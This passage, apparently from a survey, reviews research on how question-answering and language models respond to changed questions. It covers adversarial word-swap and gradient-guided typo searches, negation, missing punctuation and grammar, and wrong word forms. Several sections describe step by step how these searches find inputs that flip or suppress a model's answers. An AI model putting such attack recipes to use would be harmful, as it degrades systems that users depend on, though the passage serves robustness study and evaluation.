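Letting DrQA adjust its word vectors during training also raised the scores on both synonyms and nearest words. But when a question's meaning changed seriously, DrQA still kept its answer about as often as before, on 62% to 64% of such questions.

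### Searching for questions that keep the answer

Rychalska and colleagues attributed the problem to the word vectors. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in BERT, even though BERT computes a new vector for each word from its sentence. They tested a large BERT model that was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and could decline to answer. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", it correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

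They found such questions with a search:

1. Take a question that the model answers and try random replacements for one of its words. In one version of the search, a name gives way to another name of the same type, such as a city for a city. In the other, a word gives way to another of the same part of speech, such as "betrayed" for "patronized".
2. Run the model on each new question. If any of them gives the original answer a higher probability than the original question did, the search has succeeded.
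3. Otherwise keep the five most promising questions, replace another word in each, and repeat for up to six rounds.

The condition in step 2 is strict, since a model that keeps its answer with slightly lower confidence does not count as a failure. Swapping parts of speech succeeded on more than 60% of the questions with 32 replacements in a single round, and on 95% with a larger search. Swapping names succeeded on 54.7% with 256 replacements per round and six rounds.

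Some successes don't reveal a fault, because a program that swaps words can produce nonsense or a question with the same answer. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful cases of each kind. Only 51% of the part-of-speech swaps produced a sensible question that the old answer no longer fitted, compared with 84% of the name swaps. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives a little under half of all questions for either kind of swap, which is a better estimate of the fault than 95%. This is still a worst-case figure, because the search could run the model up to 7,680 times on one question. It does not measure how often BERT would keep its answer after a single random change.

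Welbl and colleagues tried two defences, both of which add changed questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct response. Data augmentation draws the changes at random, and adversarial training searches for changes that fool the current model. The table gives the share of questions on which name swaps succeeded, followed by F1 on SQuAD 2.0.

| Training of BERT | Swaps succeed, 32 tries per round (%) | Swaps succeed, 256 tries per round (%) | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
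|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 4.5 | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Data augmentation looks better and did not lower the overall score, but part of its success may come from the model declining to answer more often, because it lowered F1 on answerable questions by 4.9 points and raised it on unanswerable ones by about as much. Adversarial training lowered F1 on answerable questions by less than a point and still halved the success rate of the larger search. Both defences also worked against names that had not appeared in the training changes.

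### Whether the data or the model is at fault

Researchers disagree about why models keep their answers. Rychalska and colleagues concluded from the verb experiment that the problem lies in SQuAD, and that DrQA learned exactly what this training data required. A given name or noun usually appears in only one sentence of a SQuAD passage, so a model can find that sentence and pick a phrase of the right type. The verb would matter only if the passage described the same people doing several things.

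Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how often such matching is enough. For each question in the SQuAD development set, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, leaving out very common words. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of the questions, although the passages average about five sentences. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others. A model can pick out the right sentence from a partial match. The overlap between SQuAD questions and their passages is 53% for all words and 49% for content words, according to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025).

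These figures show that matching usually works on SQuAD, but not that SQuAD caused models to rely on it. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the cause in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* by controlling the training data. They took SQuAD questions that ask who, when or where and reworded them by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English, so that few words matched the passage. They made two versions of each question. In the hard version, the passage contained several names or dates of the right type, and the model had to recognise the reworded description to choose between them. In the easy version, they deleted the sentences with the other candidates, so the model could find the only date from the word "when" alone.

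BiDAF, a simple model from 2016, scored 69 F1 on hard test questions when it trained only on hard questions, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. BERT's scores fell too. BiDAF could therefore learn the harder skill, but learned it less well when the data rarely required it. This supports the view that data is to blame, but the experiment also shows that training favors the easier skill. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on its easy training questions and 350 on the hard ones. It also needed only 96 of the numbers in its last layer to do well on the easy questions, compared with 384 for the hard ones. When models can learn either skill, they learn the easier one first, even when half the training questions are hard.

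Welbl and colleagues interpret this fault as a lack of question comprehension, noting that models with lower SQuAD scores were also more vulnerable to these changes. RoBERTa, which scores higher than BERT, kept its answer on 34.5% of questions after name swaps, compared with 54.7% for BERT. Their BERT model had also been trained on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, so its training did reward using the whole question.

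Training on SQuAD 2.0 tests both views. If the data causes the problem, questions where matching gives the wrong answer should remove most of it. If models cannot understand questions, they should learn a new shortcut from the new data. There is evidence for both outcomes.

Welbl and colleagues ran a small search for name swaps that changed a question but not the model's answer. It succeeded on 70% of questions with a BERT model trained on SQuAD 1.1 and on 34% with one trained on SQuAD 2.0. Part of this difference arises because only the second model can decline to answer. Their data augmentation experiment more clearly supports the data view, because better training data helped a model use more of the question. They trained a smaller BERT model on passages that each contained only one person, date or number that could be the answer, then tested it on passages with several. On questions about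 numbers it scored 48.0 F1, compared with 80.5 for a model trained on the same kind of mixed passages as the test set. Adding changed questions with no answer to the training data raised the score to 58.9, recovering about a third of the loss. On questions about people and dates, it recovered between a quarter and a third.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared the two versions of SQuAD by training BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a relative of BERT that learns by predicting spans of text) on each. They added one misleading sentence, like those of Jia and Liang, to each passage. This changes the passage instead of the question, but it also tests whether a model rejects a close match that is wrong.

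RoBERTa lost less F1 on answerable questions after training on unanswerable ones, but only when it had to give an answer. When it could decline, it lost 21.0 points after training on SQuAD 1.1 and 26.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. The SQuAD 2.0 model often rejected the misleading sentence but then declined to answer instead of going back to the correct sentence. When Tran and colleagues did not allow it to decline, it lost only 16.4 points. Under the same rule, SQuAD 2.0 training also reduced the losses of BERT and SpanBERT by 5.7 and 7.4 points.

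To test what these models had learned, they then added a sentence to each passage that repeated much of the question but contradicted it with "not". For a question about which choice is typically left independent, they added that the "base64 choice" is left "not independent". The correct answer was still in the passage, and the added sentence should not have misled any reader, but F1 fell by almost 60 points for all three models. RoBERTa's F1 dropped from 78.1 to 21.0, mostly because it declined questions that it had answered before.

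These models did register the "not". Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and decide from that sentence alone whether the question has an answer. This shortcut works on SQuAD 2.0 because its workers wrote unanswerable questions to resemble a sentence in the passage. The new data had taught the models to check a match more carefully, but they still relied on matching. Which shortcut a model learns depends on the data, but shortcuts are easy to learn, which explains why correcting one dataset did not produce a model that uses the whole question.

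### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Today's language models are trained on far more than Wikipedia paragraphs, and they can reply that a question has no answer. In *LastingBench*, the closest repeat of the early experiments, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite questions to contradict the originals, left the passages unchanged, and allowed the models to answer "I don't know". On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, eight models still gave the original answer to between 13% (DeepSeek-V3) and 40% (Claude 3 Haiku) of all questions. DeepSeek-V3 had answered 71% of the original questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku 60%, so the repeated answers come to roughly 18% and 67% of those. On a second set of questions about long documents, the range was 2% to 20% of all questions. Some rewritten questions may not have contradicted the originals, which would make these figures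 too high.

Fang and colleagues blame memorised answers, because the models could answer many HotpotQA questions without the passages. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answered the most questions without passages (41% and 39%), were the two least likely to repeat the original answer, which does not fit this explanation well.

Memory clearly affects the answer when a question closely resembles a famous one. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 well-known riddles and on versions with a few words changed to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The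 100 adults tested showed the reverse pattern, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The more closely a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the better it did on the real version and the worse on the altered one. The models all ran without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) reports a similar result for programming tasks. With 90% of the task description removed, six models, three of them built for reasoning, still produced code that passed the original tests in 85% of cases. They probably matched the remaining text to familiar tasks.

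Yoon and colleagues show that memory cannot fully explain why models repeat their answers. They built 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "not" or "never". Unlike DrQA with the reversed verbs, a model always has a right answer available, since any city other than Madrid answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 39.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 71.1%. Two of the six sources of questions supply documents about invented people, whom no model could know from its training. On one of them, SynthWorlds, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 65.1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 68.4%. SynthWorlds has only 840 pairs, but these rates are as high as on questions about the real world.

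Some of these repeated answers may be reasonable. Few people would ask what is not the capital of a country, and someone who types "What is not the capital of Kazakhstan?" may well have meant "now". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and clear, but they deliberately kept unusual ones. A model that has learned to ignore typos might treat "not" as one. The safest reply would be to ask what the user meant or point out the problem, but models are often poor at this. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 question sets, including SQuAD 2.0. Many of the questions have no definite answer. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than small ones at declining to answer, and two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they came from.

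Models were more likely to repeat an answer the more confident they had been in it. Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason inside Gemma 3 12B. "Not" weakens the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens those that promote other cities, but the model can still give the original answer if it was strongly supported. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it did not. The researchers then trained the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident in the original answer. Training used only simple factual questions, and on those the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five sources it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, while the model's average score on four general tests fell by less than half a point.

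## Typos in important words and typos in unimportant ones

A model that depends on a few words of a question can be both oversensitive and overstable. For example, suppose a passage reads, "The Danube flows through Vienna. The Vltava flows through Prague." A simple matching program gives each sentence points for the question words it contains: 3 for "Vienna", 1 for "flows" and 0.5 for "through". It then returns the river from the sentence with more points.

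| Question | Danube sentence | Vltava sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | 4.5 | 1.5 | Danube |
| Which river flows through Vienma? | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| Which river flwos through Vienna? | 3.5 | 0.5 | Danube |
| Which river avoids Vienna? | 3 | 0 | Danube |

With a typo in "Vienna", the matcher can no longer pick an answer because the two sentences score the same. A typo in "flows" doesn't change its answer, since both sentences lose the same point. But the matcher also returns the Danube when asked which river avoids Vienna.

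In the matcher, typos do the most harm in the words with the most points, and a typo in "flows" does none. In experiments on BERT, typos in important words also do harm, but typos in words that seem not to matter cause heavy losses too.

### Searching for a harmful typo

Sun and colleagues misspelt SQuAD questions with a program that searches for a typo that changes BERT's answer:

1. It splits the question into subword tokens and computes the gradient of the model's loss for each one. The loss is a number that rises as the correct answer becomes less probable, so a token has a large gradient if a small change in its vector would change the loss a lot.
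2. It takes the token with the largest gradient and finds the word that contains it. For comparison, other runs use the word with the smallest gradient or a random word.
3. It lists typos of that word. They include inserted, deleted and swapped letters, wrong keys, spellings that sound similar ("agg" for "egg") and common misspellings from Wikipedia.
4. It puts each typo into the question in turn and runs the model. If the answer changes, the search stops.
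5. If no typo changes the answer, it keeps the one with the highest score and returns to step 1, until it reaches a set number of typos.

On SQuAD, Sun and colleagues allowed only one typo per question.

| Word with the typo | EM | F1 | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 88.2 | |
| Largest gradient | 23.6 | 45.9 | 42.3 |
| Random | 35.6 | 60.5 | 27.7 |
| Smallest gradient | 41.8 | 67.6 | 20.6 |

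The order is what the matcher would produce. Surprisingly, in the last row, BERT lost almost half of its exact answers after a single typo in the word that seemed to matter least.

The scores also suggest that typos in important and unimportant words lead to different mistakes. An exact answer has an F1 of 1, so subtracting EM from F1 and dividing by the share of inexact answers gives the average F1 of those answers. For BERT, this average is 0.44 when the typo is in the word with the smallest gradient, 0.29 when it is in the word with the largest, and 0.40 on clean questions. Probably, a typo in an unimportant word often changes where the answer starts or ends, as from "32" to "32 provinces", while a typo in an important word more often leads the model to pick an answer from another part of the passage.

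The same search gave different results on film reviews. One typo lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 20 points, but only when it was in the word with the largest gradient. A typo in a random word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%, and one in the word with the smallest gradient lowered it to 91.7%. Even with ten typos in words with small gradients, accuracy was 83.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more brittle at question answering. But a review has only two possible labels, while a passage has thousands of possible answers, so a small shift in the scores is far more likely to change the model's answer on SQuAD.

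The gradient is also an imperfect measure of a word's importance. It reflects the effect of tiny changes to the word's vector, whereas a typo replaces the whole vector. When the model is confident, the gradient can be close to zero even for words that the answer depends on. Some of the SQuAD words with the smallest gradients may therefore have been important.

### Which typos people notice

Sun and colleagues also asked ten people to look for typos in 100 of the film-review sentences, giving them three seconds for each. When the program could make one typo per sentence, they found a typo in an average of 15.9 sentences if it was in the word with the largest gradient, and in 19.8 if it was in the word with the smallest. When the program could make up to five, the averages were 18.8 and 41.3.

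According to the researchers, words with small gradients are often very common ones, such as "the" and "it", which are so familiar that people notice when they are misspelled. For example, "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd to a person, but the typo did not change BERT's judgement of the review.

The wide gap with five typos probably exaggerates the difference. The search stops as soon as the model's answer changes, which happens sooner when the typos are in important words, so many of those sentences contained fewer than five typos. The comparison with a single typo is the fairest, and the gap there is only about four sentences in 100.

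Research on proofreading gives mixed support. Saint-Aubin, Losier and colleagues report in *Are Letter Detection and Proofreading Tasks Equivalent?* that readers searching for misspellings miss them more often in function words than in content words. But Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) describe a 1980 experiment in which people detected misspellings of "the" more accurately than misspellings of other words. Noticing a typo is also different from being misled by it, and the ten readers did not answer any questions, so their results do not show which typos would make a person misunderstand.

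### Misspelling every word of one kind

In NoiseQA, Ravichander and colleagues compared words by type instead of using gradients. One version of the questions had a random typo in every function word, defined as conjunctions, pronouns and articles. Another had one in every content word, limited to nouns and adjectives. They also tested BERT on questions with all the words of one type deleted. BERT's F1 on clean questions was 84.7.

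| Change to the questions | F1, function words | F1, content words |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in every word of this type | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Every word of this type deleted | 67.8 | 66.0 |

Typos in content words lowered scores by 11.7 points, and typos in function words lowered them by 6.7. Ravichander and colleagues take this to confirm that some words matter more than others for finding the answer.

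The two versions probably contained different numbers of typos, though. In "How many provinces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?", the paper's definitions give at least five content words and only two function words, both "the". If other questions are similar, a typo in one function word may do as much harm as a typo in one content word. Another reason for doubt is that typos in a random quarter of all words, including verbs and prepositions, lowered BERT's score by 11.0 points, almost as much as typos in every noun and adjective. The definitions leave out verbs, so the test cannot show whether BERT ignores them.

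BERT's score fell less when a word was misspelt than when it was deleted, so it still got some information from the misspelt words. It scored 66.0 even with all the nouns and adjectives deleted from the question, so it often found the answer from what was left, perhaps because the passage contained only one answer of the right kind.

### Why one typo cost more than many

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a single typo in an unimportant word lowered BERT's score by 20.6 points. In NoiseQA, a typo in every function word lowered it by 6.7 points. Most of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the typos. Sun and colleagues tried one typo after another until the answer changed, which is close to a worst-case test, while NoiseQA used one randomly drawn version of each question, which is an average-case test.

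Sun and colleagues do not report how many typos they tried per word, but it could be dozens. "Provinces" has 34 possible typos, made up of 9 deletions, 8 swaps of neighbouring letters and 17 replacements by the letter to the left or right on the keyboard. If each of these independently had a 2% chance of changing the answer, at least one would do so about half the time. BERT lost roughly that share of its exact answers to typos in the words with the smallest gradients.

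On the film reviews, up to ten typos in random words cut BERT's accuracy to 39.3%, while guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy can fall that far below guessing only if the program keeps searching for typos that produce the wrong label.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares typos chosen by a search with random typos on the same language models. The search makes many versions of a question, each with a typo in one of the words with large gradients. It keeps the version that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", then repeats the process to add the next typo. Averaged over three sets of questions, four of these typos lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 50.1% to 38.2%, while random typos lowered it to 47.5%. The typos found for Mistral 7B also lowered the accuracy of a larger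 model, Vicuna 33B, by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random typos. Their effect is therefore not limited to the model used in the search. But the search chooses both the words and the typos, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Both figures for BERT are correct, but the loss of 20.6 points only shows how many questions have at least one seemingly unimportant word where a typo can harm BERT's answer. Some of those typos may also have changed the meaning of the question, because Sun and colleagues did not check whether a person could still answer it.

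### Reliance on key words

The placement of typos does matter when researchers do not search for harmful ones. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) tested a system that finds relevant passages for a question, which many question-answering systems do before reading comprehension. The system uses BERT to turn the question and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the question's. The researchers set the chance of a typo at 20% per word and varied which words could be affected.

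| Typos in the question | Questions with the answer in the top 20 passages (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2 |
| In any word | 64.0 |
| Only outside very common words | 55.5 |
| Only in phrases that also occur in the right passage | 53.4 |

The phrases in the last row are often names or titles, such as "president of the united states". This supports the idea that the system relies most on the words that connect a question to its passage, as the matcher relies on "Vienna". Another explanation is that these words tend to be rare. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that results were worse the less often a misspelt word had appeared in the training questions. A typo in a rare name is harder to repair than one in a common word, regardless of how much the word matters to the question.

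In AdvRACE, Si and colleagues swapped letters only in words they considered essential for the answer, and BERT lost almost 20 points. They did not test the same number of swaps in other words, so we cannot tell how much of this loss came from the choice of words.

Relying on key words is also not a fault in itself, since nobody can answer the question about Vienna without knowing which city it is about. A person who reads "Vienma" restores the name. If the typo makes a model answer wrongly, the model may have relied on the right word and failed to recognise it. The matcher is a bad reader because it ignores the difference between "flows through" and "avoids", and a typo experiment contains no questions that test this. Sensitivity to typos in a word can therefore show that a model uses the word, but not that it ignores the rest of the question.

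The BERT model kept its answer when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline", which is hard to explain if it simply relies on key words. If BERT needed the name, a completely different name should do at least as much harm as a misspelt one. The example came from a search for such cases, so it does not show what usually happens, but it suggests that a typo can do more harm than the loss of the word alone.

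### Harm from unfamiliar text

The matcher would lose nothing from a typo in an unimportant word, so matching can't explain the 20.6 points that BERT lost. The search for harmful typos accounts for much of the size of the loss, but it can only find such typos if they exist. They probably exist because unfamiliar text disturbs the model in general. An odd string anywhere in the question can shift all the start and end scores, and if the two best spans score almost the same, the answer can change even when the misspelt word hardly matters.

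*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence of such a disturbance. The researchers trained a small language model on simple stories without typos. It read one letter at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into pieces. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. When every word of a story contained a typo, the model's vectors needed nearly 30% more features than for clean text. The number of features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, which the researchers chose at random. In larger models, accuracy fell as the number of typos rose. In Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of these whose internal vectors they examined, the number of features rose too. But the typos could have caused both changes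 separately, so this does not prove that the extra features caused the wrong answers.

Deleting the misspelt word is a more direct test, because if a typo only removes the word's information, deletion should do as much harm as the typo. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas deleted the misspelt words and gave the rest of each question to their original system. When the misspelt word was unimportant, this worked almost as well as a system they had trained to handle typos. When it was important, keeping the misspelt word worked better than deleting it. A misspelt unimportant word therefore seems to do more harm than no word at all, while a misspelt important word still carries some useful information.

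The deletion results in NoiseQA suggest the opposite. Removing all function words lowered BERT's score by 16.9 points, while misspelling them lowered it by only 6.7. Deletion is a harsher test because a question without any function words is unlike anything in SQuAD. Models can also use information in function words, whether or not they should. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that a model that answers questions about tables chose one of its operations because of the word "at" in "what ethnicity is at the top?" Without that word, it gave the wrong answer. Dropping very common words from the questions lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. Some of the harm from typos in "unimportant" words may therefore come from models relying on words that people would not expect to matter.

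In recent language models, typos in unimportant words seem to do much less harm than typos in important ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. They swapped letters either in the text that the solution needed or in an irrelevant stretch of the same length. Across four models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant text and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant text. The margin of error on the smaller figure runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 6.2, so the true effect may be zero. The models gave extra attention to misspelt words in both cases, but this was harmful only when the solution needed those words.

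Some of the 21.0-point loss is not due to model error, because a swap within a number can create a different problem, as when 48 becomes 84. Among problems that the models had solved without typos, they failed 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time when it did not. The irrelevant text was also a separate sentence, which a model can ignore as a whole. The experiment did not test typos in words that sit among those the model needs, such as a misspelt "flows" between "river" and "Vienna".

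## Grammatical errors, missing words and missing punctuation

Grammatical errors leave most words spelt correctly, so the tokenizer usually cuts them into familiar pieces. For example, "schedule" typed for "scheduled" is less strange to the model than a typo like "9wn". Some grammatical errors do little harm, but a missing question mark lowered BERT's F1 more than all the errors the NoiseQA typists made, so strange pieces can't be the only cause of harm.

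### Punctuation

Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, as do many people typing queries. Ravichander and colleagues removed only the punctuation from their 1,190 SQuAD questions. They report that BERT's F1 fell by 5.1 points, although it fell by 5.5 in their more detailed scores (from 84.7 to 79.2). When they removed only the final question mark, BERT scored 79.6, so losing that one character accounts for nearly all of the drop.

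SQuAD's questions almost always end with a question mark, and BERT reads the question and the passage as one sequence, so in training the question mark nearly always came just before the marker between them. A question without it is probably a kind of input that BERT has hardly seen, though a reader can still tell from "How many provinces" that it is a question. In another test, Ravichander and colleagues replaced one name of a person, place or organisation in each question with a placeholder, and BERT's score fell by only 3.2%. Some questions contain no such name, which makes this figure smaller, but over the whole set, removing the question mark lowered BERT's score more than replacing a name did.

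Punctuation explains only some of the errors that models make on transcribed speech. Ravichander and colleagues read 50 questions that BERT had answered correctly as written but not after a speech recogniser transcribed them. In 14% of these, only the punctuation differed. In 28%, the transcript made no sense.

An extra question mark can also make a model's correct answer wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, tested BiDAF on SQuAD with "??" in place of "?". The change made 202 (3%) of the model's correct answers wrong. For example, its answer to "How long is the Rhine?" changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" when the second question mark was added.

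### Small rewordings

Ribeiro and colleagues found the double question mark with a program that looks for harmless edits that change a model's answers:

1. It translates each question into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many paraphrases.
2. It scores how well each paraphrase $x'$ keeps the meaning of the original $x$, and runs the model on those that score high enough.
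3. When a paraphrase turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the program converts the edit into general rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's".
4. It drops rules that keep the meaning less than 90% of the time, and picks a small set of the remaining ones that together break as many answers as possible.

The score in step 2 is

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

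where $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the round trip through the other languages turns $x$ into $x'$. The division is necessary because a question with many good paraphrases shares its probability among them, so each gets a low one. If the round trip returns the original with a probability of 0.2 and a paraphrase with 0.1, the paraphrase scores 0.5.

The table shows some of the rules for BiDAF. The last column gives the share of all its correct answers that became wrong.

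| Rule | Original question | Answer before | Answer after | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is" or "What has" becomes "What's" | What is the NASUWT? | Trade unions | Teachers in Wales | 2 |
| "What" before a noun becomes "Which" | What resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal | wool | 1 |
| "So" before "what" and a verb | What was Ghandi's work called? | Satyagraha | Civil Disobedience | 2 |
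| "And" before "what" and a past-tense verb | What did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor | laboratory | 2 |

These edits are not errors, so the wrong answers they cause are harder to excuse than those caused by typos. The program chose the most harmful rules it could find, and each made only 1% to 3% of the correct answers wrong. The rate is higher among the questions that a rule applies to, since "What's" can only replace "What is" or "What has" where they occur. Some of the answers counted as wrong were only shorter than before. When "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result of this publicity?", the answer changed from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct".

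The program can also produce rules that change a question's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with training in machine learning to check 20 rules for a model that answers questions about images. On average, each person accepted fewer than nine. The researchers did not run this check on the SQuAD rules, but the four in the table clearly keep the question's meaning.

### Missing words

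Basaj and colleagues concluded that question-answering models disregard grammar, based on their root questions, many of which were a single word long. This seems to conflict with NoiseQA, where BERT's F1 fell from 84.7 to 67.8 when the questions lacked function words.

Both results can be true. A score of 67.8 is 80% of 84.7, so in most cases the model still found the answer, as Basaj and colleagues would expect. But a root question is a short version that still worked, and they judged its answer leniently. Their result shows that models can still answer many questions that have lost their grammar. In NoiseQA, every question lost the same kinds of word whether or not the answer depended on them, and the score fell by about a fifth. Basaj and colleagues also noticed that DrQA sometimes answered a question wrongly and then correctly once they had removed a few words, so it had not been ignoring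 those words.

Translation errors give more evidence that grammar affects the answer. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 questions that BERT answered correctly in the original English but wrongly after Google's system had translated them from Hindi into English. In 10% of them, the translation had swapped who did what, so that "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?" A model that only matched content words would probably have given the same answer to both, but BERT did not, although the changed name may also have contributed.

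Some people now leave out grammatical words on purpose, because companies charge for language models by the token. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested whether this saves money and how it changes the answers. A program labelled each word's part of speech, then removed more and more kinds of word. At the first level it dropped articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs such as "can". At the second it kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, and at the third only nouns and numbers. The Ottoman question would become "How many provinces did Ottoman empire contain 17th century?" and then roughly "provinces did Ottoman empire contain century", which has lost "How many". The table gives accuracy on BoolQ and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

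| Model and test | Full text | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 82.9 | 77.2 | 46.4 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BoolQ | 82.6 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4, GSM8K | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 |

On BoolQ, the three models lost between 5.6 and 7.4 points at the first level. The program seems to have dropped words from the whole message, including the passage, which is a harsher test than dropping them from the question alone. The losses on maths problems were larger, probably because short words such as "per" and "than" determine the calculation.

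The figures for the second and third levels are hard to interpret. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time, yet GPT-4o scored 5.7%. The scoring program must have failed to find a "yes" or "no" in most replies, and Adeyemi and colleagues count such replies as wrong. These replies are understandable, because without its verb and function words a question like "is harry potter and the escape from gringotts a roller coaster ride" is a list of nouns, and a person might also respond by describing the ride. The same problem affects some scores on full questions. On one multiple-choice test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% because the program could extract an answer from only 3.7% of its replies.

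Dropping grammar did not save much money either. At the first level, questions were about 15 tokens shorter, but three of the four commercial models wrote longer replies, and their average cost per question rose by 3% to 15%. Only GPT-4o became cheaper, by 2.6%.

### Wrong word forms

People who learn English as a second language often choose the wrong form of a word, such as "return" for "returned" or "is" for "are". Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, built a program called Morpheus that searches for the wrong forms that do a model most harm:

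1. It goes through the question and stops at each noun, verb and adjective.
2. It lists the other forms of that word, usually fewer than five. A noun can only become another form of the noun, so that "duck" the bird does not turn into "ducked".
3. It tries each form, keeps the one that raises the model's loss most, and moves on to the next word with that change in place.
4. It stops as soon as the model's answer gets an F1 of 0. If it reaches the end without success, it tries again from the last word to the first.

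For example, Morpheus turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A BERT model answered "2018" to the original question but replied that the altered one had no answer. The table compares Morpheus with a program that gives every noun, verb and adjective a random form. The scores are F1 on questions that have an answer.

| Model | Training data | Correct forms | Random forms | Most harmful forms |
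|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD 1.1 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |

Wrong word forms chosen at random did little harm to models that had to give an answer. BERT lost 2.2 points, compared with 11.0 in NoiseQA when a quarter of the words had typos. One likely reason is that "schedule" is an ordinary word that often appears in the same contexts as "scheduled". Even the most harmful forms lowered this BERT model's score by about 10 points, although Morpheus could change every noun, verb and adjective. In the search by Sun and colleagues, a single typo lowered BERT's score by 20 to 42 points. Morpheus also has far fewer options to try, since a word has only a few forms but dozens of possible typos.

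The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost much more, and Tan and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to reply that there is no answer. They suggest that a model that must always answer leaves more room around each possible answer, so a slightly odd question still leads to the same one. A model that can decline has to fit "no answer" in between, so a small change in the question is more likely to change its reply. They did not test this explanation. The larger loss matters to users because a model that can decline is more useful, but it fails people with imperfect English more often.

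To check that the altered questions were realistic, Tan and colleagues showed 130 of the most harmful ones to paid workers. The workers judged that a person, most often an experienced second-language speaker, could have written about 94% of them. They rated about 92% as at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original. Among native speakers from the United States, the figures were 86% and 84%. About half of the implausible questions had "am" or "been" in place of "is" or "are". Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt a model, and learners may make different ones. The random forms are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

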